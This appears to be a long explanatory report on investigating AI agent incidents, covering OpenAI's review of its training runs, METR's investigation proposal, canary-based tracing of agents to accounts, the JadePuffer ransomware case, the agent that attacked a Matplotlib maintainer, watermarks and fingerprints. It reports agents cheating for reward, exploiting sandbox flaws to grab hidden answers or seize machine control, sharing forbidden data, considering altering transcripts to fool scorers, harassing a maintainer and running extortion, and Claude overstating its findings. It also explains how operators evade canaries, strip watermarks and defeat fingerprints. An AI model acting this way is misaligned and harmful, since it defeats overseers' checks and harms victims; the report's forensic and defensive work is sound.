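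The original activations will almost certainly be gone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank them as the most short-lived evidence, since the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. Investigators therefore have to rerun the same model on the recorded context. A probe's result shows only that information was present in the activations, not that the model used it. To test for a cause, investigators can strengthen or suppress the relevant activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which researchers did this with activations associated with an "evil" persona and could raise or lower the rate of harmful answers but not eliminate them.

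Comparing versions is most useful for detecting substitution or drift. Matching hashes show that two sets of weights are identical. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the model, but the change may have nothing to do with the incident. Investigators can then run both versions many times on the same context. If only the newer one misbehaves, the update is a likely cause. If both do, investigators should look at the task, the documents or earlier training.

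This comparison requires knowing which version of the model was running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it. Without such a record, a regulator may test a different model from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give no error rates for probing or weight comparison.

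### OpenAI's review of its training runs

After the July incident, OpenAI used automated reviews of reasoning, actions and outputs to look for misbehaviour in millions of past training and evaluation attempts. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed and exploited the computer systems around them. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

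OpenAI's examples show how training could have encouraged this. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach a hidden copy of the original, submitted that copy as its answer and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its tools could not set one. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward. Some agents had also trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were available.

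The test itself probably contributed as well. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

This is good evidence that impossible or very hard tasks led agents to the board, but it is not proof. The 93% measures what agents discussed, not why they first went to the board, and agents with easy tasks had little reason to ask for help. Agents that solved their tasks quickly also had less time to discover the board, so the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate. OpenAI could test the explanation by giving otherwise identical agents repaired versions of the unsolved tasks, but its report describes no such experiment.

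The rising rates during training have a similar weakness as evidence. Reward may have strengthened the behaviour, but the model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model finds more ways around a barrier. The examples of rewarded cheating make the reward explanation more convincing, but to confirm it, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without those rewards.

MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that at least 20% of the agents in the independent inquiry's dataset clearly considered altering their transcripts to fool an automated scorer. This fits a tendency to seek high scores better than a plan to escape human control. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents.

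### METR's proposal for deeper investigations

On 28 July, the day before its inquiry at OpenAI began, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate a model's tendencies after an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with outsiders leading the work or reviewing it closely. In May, METR documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

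METR's first group of questions is about the behaviour itself: which models were involved, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second group is about where the behaviour came from: whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened it, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

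METR says that to answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and permission to run automated classifiers over the training data to count similar events. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests *ablation* tests, in which developers remove part of the training data and retrain the model to see what changes.

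Ablation would address the main gap in OpenAI's explanation, but it is expensive, and a full investigation could take months even without it. METR therefore also supports narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts. A company could make later work much easier by keeping an encrypted copy of the model that investigators can run under supervision.

### Dividing responsibility among agents

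Replaying an incident with one agent removed at a time may not identify any responsible agent. This can happen when agents are interchangeable, a case HANSARD is designed to expose, or when they vote. Suppose five agents vote on whether to delete a database, three votes are enough, and all five approve. Changing any one vote would leave four in favour, so the database would still be deleted.

Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that avoids this result:

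degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make this agent's vote decisive. If all five agents approve, two others would have to switch to "no" to leave exactly three approvals, so k = 2 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If four approve, k = 1 and each approver's degree is 1/2. If exactly three approve, every approval is decisive, so k = 0 and each approver's degree is 1.

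These numbers do not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 5/3 when five agents each get 1/3, and to 3 when three agents each get 1. The HANSARD design instead uses the *Shapley value*, which divides the harm among the agents. It takes the difference each agent makes when removed and averages it over every possible order of removal. Each agent gets 1/5 when all five approve, and each approver gets 1/3 when only three do.

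Sardianos and colleagues do not use 1/(1+k) because their replay method holds other agents' actions fixed at what actually happened. They also cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched human participants' judgements of responsibility.

Either measure can make individual agents look almost blameless. If 700 agents had each been ready to carry out an attack that needed only one of them, k would be 699 and each agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/700. The company running them would be no less responsible. Sardianos and colleagues assess the accountability of people and organisations separately, according to what they could have foreseen and whether they could have intervened.

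## Tracing an agent to the account behind it

Courts and regulators can hold a company responsible for its agents only if they know which company was running them. A victim sees what an agent does, such as the messages it sends and the files it changes. The model's provider sees the text that passes through the model and knows which account it belongs to, but cannot see the victim's server. OpenAI and Hugging Face overcame this problem in July by comparing what each had found, but most victims would not know which provider to call.

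*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *agent attribution* for the missing step of tracing an agent to the account behind it, and explains why the usual methods fall short. An internet address leads at best to the firm that rents out the server. A platform username leads to an account that the operator can abandon. Police can compel a provider to identify a customer, but they first need to know which provider to ask and roughly which session to ask about. If a victim can report only that some agent caused harm, the provider has nothing to search its logs for.

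### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

A case from February 2026 shows how far a capable victim can trace an agent without help. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a code change on GitHub, where the project is developed. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) noted on 12 February.

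Nobody claimed the agent, and Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it. He asked for forensic tools, and a reader showed him how to extract the agent's public activity from GitHub. The agent had worked from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, 59 hours without a long break, and published its attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that software was acting autonomously, but it didn't show whose software it was.

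He also invited the owner to come forward and suggested a way to prove ownership without giving a name. The owner would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously with a post on the agent's blog. Posting there showed that they controlled the blog, but not who they were.

This person said that they had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine as a "social experiment" and had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company had a full record of the agent's activity. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had been posing as an agent. These odds are the judgement of a well-informed victim who had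 no logs other than GitHub's and could not verify the configuration file the operator published.

The agent's OpenClaw transcripts, the best remaining evidence, are probably gone. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. AI Investigations, an open collection of case files and guidance for investigators, lists the case as "attribution blocked".

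### The canary protocol

Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two sets of records with a *canary*, a distinctive signal that an investigator places in text the agent will read. If the agent passes that text to a hosted model, the canary appears in the provider's logs alongside an account. The protocol has four steps.

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police agency acting for the victim, places the canary. If the agent answers messages, the investigator can simply write to it. Otherwise, the investigator has to predict where it will go next, for example to the next server in a network it is working through.
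2. The investigator records when the agent took in the canary. For a message, this is the time of sending. For a planted file or page, a hidden trigger reports when the agent opens it.
3. The investigator sends the canary and the time to each participating provider, which searches only the sessions active in a narrow window around that time.
4. The provider ranks the sessions that match, and its staff review a short list. They can warn or suspend the operator, or give the account details to the investigator where the law allows.

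Watermarks and model fingerprints cannot replace this search, because at best they identify a model, and many accounts share the same one.

In the Matplotlib case, Shambaugh's comment closing the proposal could have served as a canary, though he hadn't intended it as one. The agent had almost certainly read it, and any passage works if it is long enough to be unique in the period searched. A provider could have searched for the comment in the minutes after he posted it. A week later the search would have been much less useful, because the story had spread and many people were pasting the exchange into chatbots. Shambaugh would also have needed to ask several providers, because the operator used more than one.

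The protocol assumes that providers search honestly and do not warn the operator. This assumption is reasonable when the operator is an ordinary customer, but in July OpenAI was both provider and operator, and would have been searching for evidence against itself. A provider also cannot search content it never kept, so the search could miss customers with zero data retention.

### Exact-text and meaning-based canaries

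An *exact-text canary* is a string, such as a random code, that the provider finds by searching its logs for an exact match. Such a canary is enough if the operator passes everything to the model unaltered, as someone whose agent causes harm by accident usually does. But an operator who expects to be traced can reword or filter what the agent reads, which may destroy the string.

A *meaning-based canary* is a property of the content, such as a style of speech, a topic or the purpose of a web page. The provider detects it with a classifier, so it can still be found if the wording changes. But ordinary sessions have such properties too, and an angry tone, for example, would match far too many conversations.

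The investigator therefore uses several properties, secretly drawing *k* at random from a catalogue suited to the setting and working them all into the content. The provider counts a session as a match only if it finds at least *m* of those *k*. The catalogue for web pages had 28 entries, including travel sites, hobby sites and campaigns by nonprofits. To choose them, Chocron and colleagues checked how often each candidate property appeared in 500 ordinary items. They dropped very rare properties, which would stand out to the operator, and very common ones, which would give the provider little evidence of a match.

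A lower *m* makes the rule harder to evade. Suppose an operator removes half of the 28 properties from everything the agent reads, without knowing which five the investigator has drawn. A rule that requires four of the five would then fail 84% of the time. A rule that requires two would fail 16% of the time, but it would also match many more innocent sessions.

### Tests in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested both kinds of canary in synthetic conversations, on web pages from a public archive, and in 15 hacking challenges that a small model tried to solve. They ran the tests on their own systems, not in a commercial provider's logs.

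When the input wasn't filtered, exact-text canaries worked every time in conversations and in the hacking challenges. Software often strips parts of a web page before it reaches the model, so the canary's position matters. In the cyber tests, a filter that removed tracking codes let through 90% of the canaries placed in filenames but only 24% of those in the page's hidden descriptive tags. An agent needs filenames to navigate, so a filter can't safely remove them.

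Filtering also made the agent worse at its task. It solved 46% of the challenges without a filter, 27% with one that removed tracking codes in general, and 9% with one that searched specifically for canaries.

For meaning-based canaries, the table gives the results with five properties in each session. "Recovery" is the share of marked items that the provider correctly matched.

| Setting | Matches required | Recovery | False-positive rate | Recovery after general rewording | Recovery against a knowledgeable operator |
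|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The knowledgeable operator in the last column knew the whole catalogue but not which properties the investigator had chosen. Knowing the catalogue was enough to defeat most tracing in conversations, where a property may appear in only one or two sentences. A web page repeats its purpose in its menus, headings and text, so it is much harder to disguise.

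Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data and may have raised recovery. The cyber false-positive rate comes from only 150 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.5% and 8%. Chocron and colleagues also chose the cyber classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each option performed.

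Evasion can degrade an agent's work, but nobody has measured by how much in the case where recovery dropped to 19.2%. In a separate test with nine properties per conversation, a similar attempt cut recovery only from 100% to 84.7%, while more than doubling the length of the messages and losing 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in them. In the cyber setting, evasion cut the share of challenges solved from 39% to 17% with six properties and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five properties, the agent solved slightly more under evasion, 25% against 21%, but this difference is probably noise because the comparison used only 28 sessions.

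An operator who also knew the matching rule could escape completely by abandoning every session that might contain a canary. In the tests, this meant giving up 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of ordinary web pages and 43% of ordinary cyber sessions. Someone breaking into one company could hardly accept such losses, but a mass scammer might, because they could make up for them by starting six times as many conversations.

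### Searching 50,000 sessions

The base-rate effect applies to canaries as well as monitors. Suppose 50,000 sessions were active in the search window and one of them was the agent's. At the rates in the table, the provider would wrongly match about 750 sessions using the conversation rule and 5,300 using the web rule.

Chocron and colleagues also report a stricter rule for conversations, which requires six matches out of nine. It recovers 79% of marked conversations and has a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Among 50,000 sessions it would produce 100 false candidates, so fewer than one candidate in a hundred would be the right one.

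The investigator could place a second canary in the same session, with a new secret selection, and ask for sessions that match both. If the two results are independent, their probabilities multiply:

expected false candidates = 50,000 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.2

recovery = 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 62%

A candidate that passed both tests would be the right one about three times in four, but the investigator would miss the agent 38% of the time, up from 21%.

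Independence is doubtful, however. A long conversation that touches on many subjects could match almost any selection from the catalogue, and if it matches once by accident it is more likely to do so again. Suppose that 1% of sessions are like this and each has a 20% chance of a false match, while the others never match. The average false-positive rate is still 0.2%. But now 500 sessions each have a 4% chance of matching twice, which gives 20 false candidates, a hundred times as many as before. The general formula is:

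expected false candidates = *N* × (*f*² + *s*²)

Here *N* is the number of sessions, *f* is the average false-positive rate and *s*² is the variance of that rate between sessions. Independence is the special case where every session has the same rate, so *s*² is zero. In the worst case, the same 100 sessions match both canaries, so the second removes none of them.

Recovery is less sensitive to this assumption. If each canary works 79% of the time, both will work 58% to 79% of the time, however their failures are related.

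Chocron and colleagues warn that the frequency of each property does not show how often properties occur together. Someone could test this directly on their released data by applying two secret selections to each of the 180,000 unmarked conversations and counting those that match both. If the matches were independent, there would be about 0.7 double matches on average, whereas in the example above there would be 72.

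Investigators can reduce the number of false candidates by placing the second canary hours after the first, because many innocent sessions will have ended in between. They can also add a random code, which will almost never match by accident if it gets through. But they usually don't know which provider the agent uses, and every extra provider they ask adds more false candidates, who are innocent users whose sessions staff may have to read.

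### Signed requests, agent identifiers and identity checks

Canaries help only if someone has noticed an agent and can still reach it. Another approach is to attach an identity to the agent's traffic or the operator's account before anything goes wrong.

*Signed requests* let a website check which company's agent is visiting. Most automated visitors only state a name, which anyone can copy. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main protocol for signing requests. The company running the agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its own web domain. Its software signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, so logged signatures are much better evidence of where a request came from than an internet address.

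Adoption is at an early stage. Engineers at Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare wrote the technical standard, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), which was still a draft in September 2026. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, but few were signed by the end of the month, according to Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026). Google, Shopify and several browser makers have also backed PACT, a separate Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents, as Montti reported in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (2026).

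A signature identifies the company that runs the agent service, but thousands of customers may be using the same service. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a problem for websites, which see an intermediary and not the user behind it. An *agent identifier* marks which user or agent sent the request. One example is the Hashed User ID, covered in Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). It lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, when it might otherwise have had to block everyone using that agent. A victim could also give the identifier to the company, which could then look up the account without a canary.

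How much privacy users lose depends on how the identifier is designed. An identifier that stays the same lets a website link all of a user's visits, and if every website receives the same one, they can combine their records. Hashing does not prevent this, and if a company computed the hash from an email address alone, anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match. Using a different identifier for each website would limit tracking, and the company could still trace each one to the account.

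Neither measure works on an operator who refuses to take part. Manic explains in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (2026) that Cloudflare's August scheme for giving agents an identity is optional. An attacker can leave requests unsigned, or register a new domain and sign them with an untraceable key. Some agents also work inside a customer's own browser, where a website may be unable to distinguish them from an ordinary logged-in person. For this reason, Loosemore advises organisations in *Know Your Agent* (2026) to limit consequential actions whether or not they can tell that an agent is involved. He also recommends checking what the customer allowed an agent to do and issuing a receipt for each action, which would give an investigator a record of who authorised what. Reyzelman points out in *Intent, Not Identity* (2026) that a valid signature is not evidence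 of good intentions.

*Customer identity checks* cover the last step, linking the account to a person or organisation. The provider asks customers to prove who they are before they can open an account or use certain models. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. These checks do not require the agent's traffic to carry any signal, but they help only once someone has found the account.

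Identity verification is also the most intrusive of these measures. The provider, or a contractor, has to handle identity documents from many people who will never do anything wrong, and a leak could connect their names to their prompts. People without an accepted document lose access. A criminal can still steal or buy a verified account, in which case the name on it belongs to another victim.

| Measure | What it connects | Adoption by late 2026 | Main privacy cost |
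|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | An observed agent to a session and account | Research tests | Providers scan unrelated sessions, and staff may read false matches |
| Signed request | A web request to the company running the agent service | Partial, under a draft standard | Websites learn which service a visitor uses |
| Agent identifier | A web request to one user of that service | Early, and often optional | Websites can link a user's visits |
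| Customer identity check | An account to a person or organisation | OpenAI, for some API models | Providers or contractors handle identity documents |

The measures work best together. A victim could use a signature to learn which company to ask, that company could use an identifier or canary to find the account, and an identity check could provide a name. The named person may still not be to blame, since a prompt injection can turn an honest customer's agent against someone else.

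### Models that run on the operator's own hardware

Provider-side tracing fails if the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. A canary still reaches the model, but the only log that contains it is on the operator's machine. No provider checks the operator's identity either. Searching every AI company's records would produce only false matches.

Tracing an agent to an account depends on where the model runs, not on whether its weights are public. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can log their requests just as any other provider can. Chocron and colleagues limit their protocol to hosted models for this reason.

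They argue that this still covers many serious attackers, who accept the risk of using a provider to get the most capable models. Their examples include the espionage campaign that used Claude Code and a lone operator who reportedly used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. But known cases are a biased sample, because investigators can learn from a provider's logs that an AI system took part, whereas they might never recognise an attack by a self-hosted agent as the work of AI. The argument also weakens as downloadable models improve. Shambaugh noted in February that such models were already widespread on personal computers, beyond the reach of the large companies' safeguards.

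When an agent is self-hosted, investigators have to rely on ordinary police work. The agent still needs a network connection and usually accounts on the platforms where it acts. Large models need expensive hardware, which many operators rent, so a cloud company may have a customer's name and payment details even though it has no record of the prompts. If police can seize the machine before the operator wipes it, they may also recover the agent's transcripts.

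## Recognising AI involvement and identifying the model or actor

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but it guessed wrongly about the model and did not know who was running it. Investigators need to establish whether an AI was acting, which model it was, and which person, group or state was behind it, and they need different evidence for each. Often, even AI involvement is not established. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) points out that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods.

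### The traces in the JadePuffer attack

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack by an operator it named JadePuffer. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case of a language model running an extortion operation from start to finish. The attacker got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, and searched the machine for passwords and keys. It then attacked a separate production database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. The attacker displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so paying the ransom would not have helped the victim. A copy of the key might survive in the agent's transcript if the software passed the displayed output back to the model.

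Sysdig had no access to the transcript or the model. It captured more than 600 commands and short programs and inferred from them that an agent was responsible.

Many of these contained comments explaining what the attacker was doing and why, including which databases were "high-ROI" targets for deletion. People rarely annotate commands they will use once, but language models often do. Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, calls such comments an increasingly reliable sign of an agent and argues that attackers would find them hard to remove. He gives no error rates, and removal looks easy, since a short program can strip comments from code. Investigators also can't use comments to distinguish an agent from a person who pasted in code that a chatbot wrote. Someone could also add comments to make a human attack look automated.

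The comments may not be true either. According to one, the attacker had already backed up the data to a particular server, but Clark found no evidence of this.

Speed is better evidence of AI involvement when the fast action also shows an understanding of the problem. At 19:34:24, the attacker created an administrator account with what was probably a blank password hash, and twelve seconds later it failed to log in. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failure, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account, generated the hash in a different way and created the account again. The next login worked. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to find the fault and write the correction.

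An ordinary script can act faster than any agent, so the 31 seconds is weak evidence without the correction. A script's author could have prepared a fallback for this one fault, but is unlikely to have prepared for all of the several unrelated problems the attacker adapted to, such as a reply in an unexpected format and a database rule that blocked a deletion. In a later attack, the same operator went through seven versions of a set of scripts in under five and a half minutes, and most versions corrected a fault in the one before.

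This is good evidence that a model wrote the commands during the attack, but weaker evidence that no person was directing it. The attacker logged in to the database with an administrator's password. Sysdig could not establish where the password came from, so a person may have supplied it. Sysdig's follow-up, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), describes a human pointing an agent at a target.

The Bitcoin address in the ransom note could have come from a model or from the operator. It is a standard example in programmers' documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, and the operator may have chosen it. Clark says Sysdig cannot tell which without seeing the agent's instructions.

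Investigators who expect to find an agent can also read too much into ordinary features. The follow-up report concerns a compiled ransomware program with built-in help text. Clark treats this text as an example of agents documenting their own tools, but human programmers have written help text for decades.

Brandefense (2026), another security company, cautions that a single vendor's research team is the only source for the incident. Sysdig did publish network addresses, file hashes and a detection rule, which other companies can check against their own records. Any matches could confirm that the attacks took place, but not that an agent carried them out.

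### Decoy systems

A *honeypot* is a decoy computer built to attract attackers and record what they do. To detect AI agents, its owner can plant instructions that a language model would follow. A conventional script would ignore them, and a person might follow them but would take longer. An attacker that follows them within a second or two is therefore probably using a language model.

Clark reports that JadePuffer acted on planted text in sessions weeks apart, in a way that made sense only if it had understood the words. This could be Sysdig's strongest evidence, because it does not depend on the attacker's style. But Sysdig published neither the text nor the response, so outsiders cannot judge how specific the reaction was. The Langflow machine was probably a decoy, although Sysdig does not say so outright. Clark mentions a file captured "inside the jail", and the attacker later got back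 into the same machine through the same flaw.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used planted instructions and response times to detect AI agents attacking a public decoy server. Over three months they recorded about 8.1 million attack attempts and found eight possible agents. Agents were rare among attackers at the time, so the base-rate effect was severe. A test that wrongly flagged one conventional attempt in a million would have produced about eight false alarms. Requiring a response to the planted instructions to be both sensible and fast makes such errors much less likely.

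A failure to respond to planted instructions is poor evidence that no AI was involved. Developers train models to resist instructions planted in what they read, and an operator can filter out the text or tell the agent to work slowly. A decoy also detects only the agents that attack it. When one does, the planted text can also serve as a canary.

### Statistical watermarks

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text as the model writes it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a widely studied version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into marked and unmarked tokens, then makes the marked ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can repeat the division and count the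 marked tokens to check for the watermark.

The test compares that count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

- T is the number of tokens tested.
- g is the number of marked tokens among them.
- γ is the share of the vocabulary that the software marks at each step.
- γT is the number of marked tokens expected without a watermark, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical distance from that number.

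Suppose that 130 of 200 tokens are marked and γ is 0.5. Chance would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Text without the watermark would score this high about once in 90,000 passages. That is convincing for one suspicious document, but screening a million unwatermarked passages at this threshold would wrongly flag about 11.

Editing weakens the pattern because each token's status depends on the one before it. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the original pattern survives only where both a token and its predecessor remain, which is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56% of the time. The other tokens are marked half the time, by chance. The expected number of marked tokens falls from 130 to about 117, and z falls to 2.4, which unmarked text reaches about once in 120 passages. An investigator would need about 630 tokens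 of the edited text to bring z back to 4.2.

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked people to paraphrase watermarked text. The researchers could still detect the watermark, but they needed 800 tokens on average to do so at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. A paragraph would be too short for this, but a long article might be enough.

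In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) queried a watermarked model to learn enough of the watermark's pattern to remove it from that model's text and forge it in other text. Each attack cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Forgery is the more serious problem for investigators, because an attacker could use it to blame another company's model.

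Watermarks are poorly suited to detecting AI use in intrusions. A command usually has to take one exact form, which leaves few token choices in which to embed a pattern. Watermarks work better on long prose, such as propaganda articles. In either case, the provider must have added the watermark, and an operator running a downloaded model can usually switch it off.

### Model fingerprints

A *model fingerprint* is a pattern of behaviour that distinguishes one model from others. Some of these patterns are unintentional. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) describes a classifier that identified which of five chatbots had written a text with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text, so they lie partly in its content and not just its wording.

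That accuracy applies only if one of the five models wrote the text. In an investigation, the author might be a sixth model, a modified version of one of the five or a person, and a classifier limited to the five will still name one of them. Investigators need a test that can also return "none of these", and a measure of how often it attributes text to a model that didn't write it.

An investigator who can talk to an agent can ask questions chosen to reveal which model it runs on. *LLMmap* (2024), by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight exchanges. This might work on an agent that answers messages from strangers, but an intruder on a server does not normally answer questions. Trent suggests that models differ in the combinations of commands they tend to use. Those differences would be more useful after an intrusion,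 but he reports no measurements of them.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a secret answer to a secret question. If a suspicious service gives that answer, it probably runs on a copy of the model. These fingerprints often survive ordinary fine-tuning, but they are less secure against someone trying to hide a model's origin. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) describes attacks that got past all ten of the recent schemes tested while keeping the model useful.

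Even a perfect result would identify only a model, so finding the account still requires searching the provider's logs, for example with the search Chocron and colleagues propose. A provider could in principle give each account its own watermark key, but it would have to test a text against every key. With a million accounts, a z threshold of 4.2 would match about 11 innocent customers by chance. To expect only one false match in a hundred such searches, the provider would need a z of about 5.6, which takes roughly 350 unedited tokens at the same 65% rate. Even then, the account might be stolen, since JadePuffer collected keys to AI services from the machine it entered.

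### Linking attacks to an operator

Investigators can often link two attacks to the same operator without knowing who it is. When JadePuffer returned in July with new ransomware, the ransom note gave the same email address as before, which Clark considers the strongest link between the campaigns. Sysdig had already published the address, so an imitator could have copied it, but one who wanted money would have had little reason to, because the victims would have written to someone else. Both attacks also came from the same network address, which is harder to copy. A single operator is the best explanation, but Sysdig doesn't name a person or a model.

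Attributing an incident to a state also requires linking the account to a person, the person to an organisation, and the organisation to a government. Mistakes are easy to make at this stage. Egan and Nie recall the crash of Australia's online census in 2016, when officials and the public speculated about foreign espionage. After months, investigators found that the cause was an amateur attack on a badly built system.

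AI providers can read what the operators asked their models to do, which gives them an advantage over most victims. In two of their attributions, they presented that evidence to the public differently.

### Anthropic's attribution to China

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. They pretended to work for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

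The full report describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored without giving a reason or a level of confidence. In its summary, Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in this, but again gives no reason. Neither version names the victims or gives the network addresses and file hashes that other companies could search for. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these details, such as protecting victims or a government investigation, and it did notify affected organisations and the authorities. But the public has no evidence for the link to China beyond Anthropic's own statements.

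Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Anthropic knew that an AI was involved because it hosted the model. The request rate helped show that people were not approving every step, but it is not enough to support a figure as specific as 80–90%.

Anthropic puts people's share of the total effort at 10–20% but does not explain how it calculated that figure, which depends on what one counts. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people's share would be between about 1% and 14%. Measured by important decisions, it would be much larger, because people chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage.

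Anthropic corrected its summary the day after publication, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error was large and affected one of the main pieces of evidence for autonomy, although several requests per second is still too fast for a person.

Outside researchers quickly challenged the autonomy claim. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Goodin, 2025) reported that some doubted attackers could get so much more from these models than other users did. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face has since shown that agents can carry out a long attack without anyone directing it. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible but does not verify the 90% figure or the link to China.

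Claude also reported obtaining credentials that turned out not to work, and presented public information as important discoveries. An investigator who relied on these reports would therefore have overestimated the damage.

### OpenAI's attributions to Russia and Iran

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two influence campaigns whose accounts it had banned. It called the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked the campaigns to those countries because the operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian or Persian, appeared to be based in Russia or Iran, and used VPNs, which hide a user's location.

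Language alone is weak evidence, because many people outside Russia write in Russian and an impostor could do so deliberately. The Russian operators revealed much more by using ChatGPT to write internal reports to their superiors about wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this led OpenAI to conclude that the operators probably controlled the centre and were not just employees or observers. The centre's local researchers apparently did not know whom they were working for, so an investigator who started with the names on its publications would have accused the wrong people.

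OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a Russian agency. It noted that the operators asked about Politology, a reported successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. That could mean they worked for it, but rivals or contractors might be just as curious. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that Prigozhin's old network has reportedly come under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Each step in linking the campaign to that agency adds uncertainty. If there were three steps, each 80% likely given the one before, the whole chain would be only 51% likely.

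| | Espionage campaign | Dark Clark | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|---|
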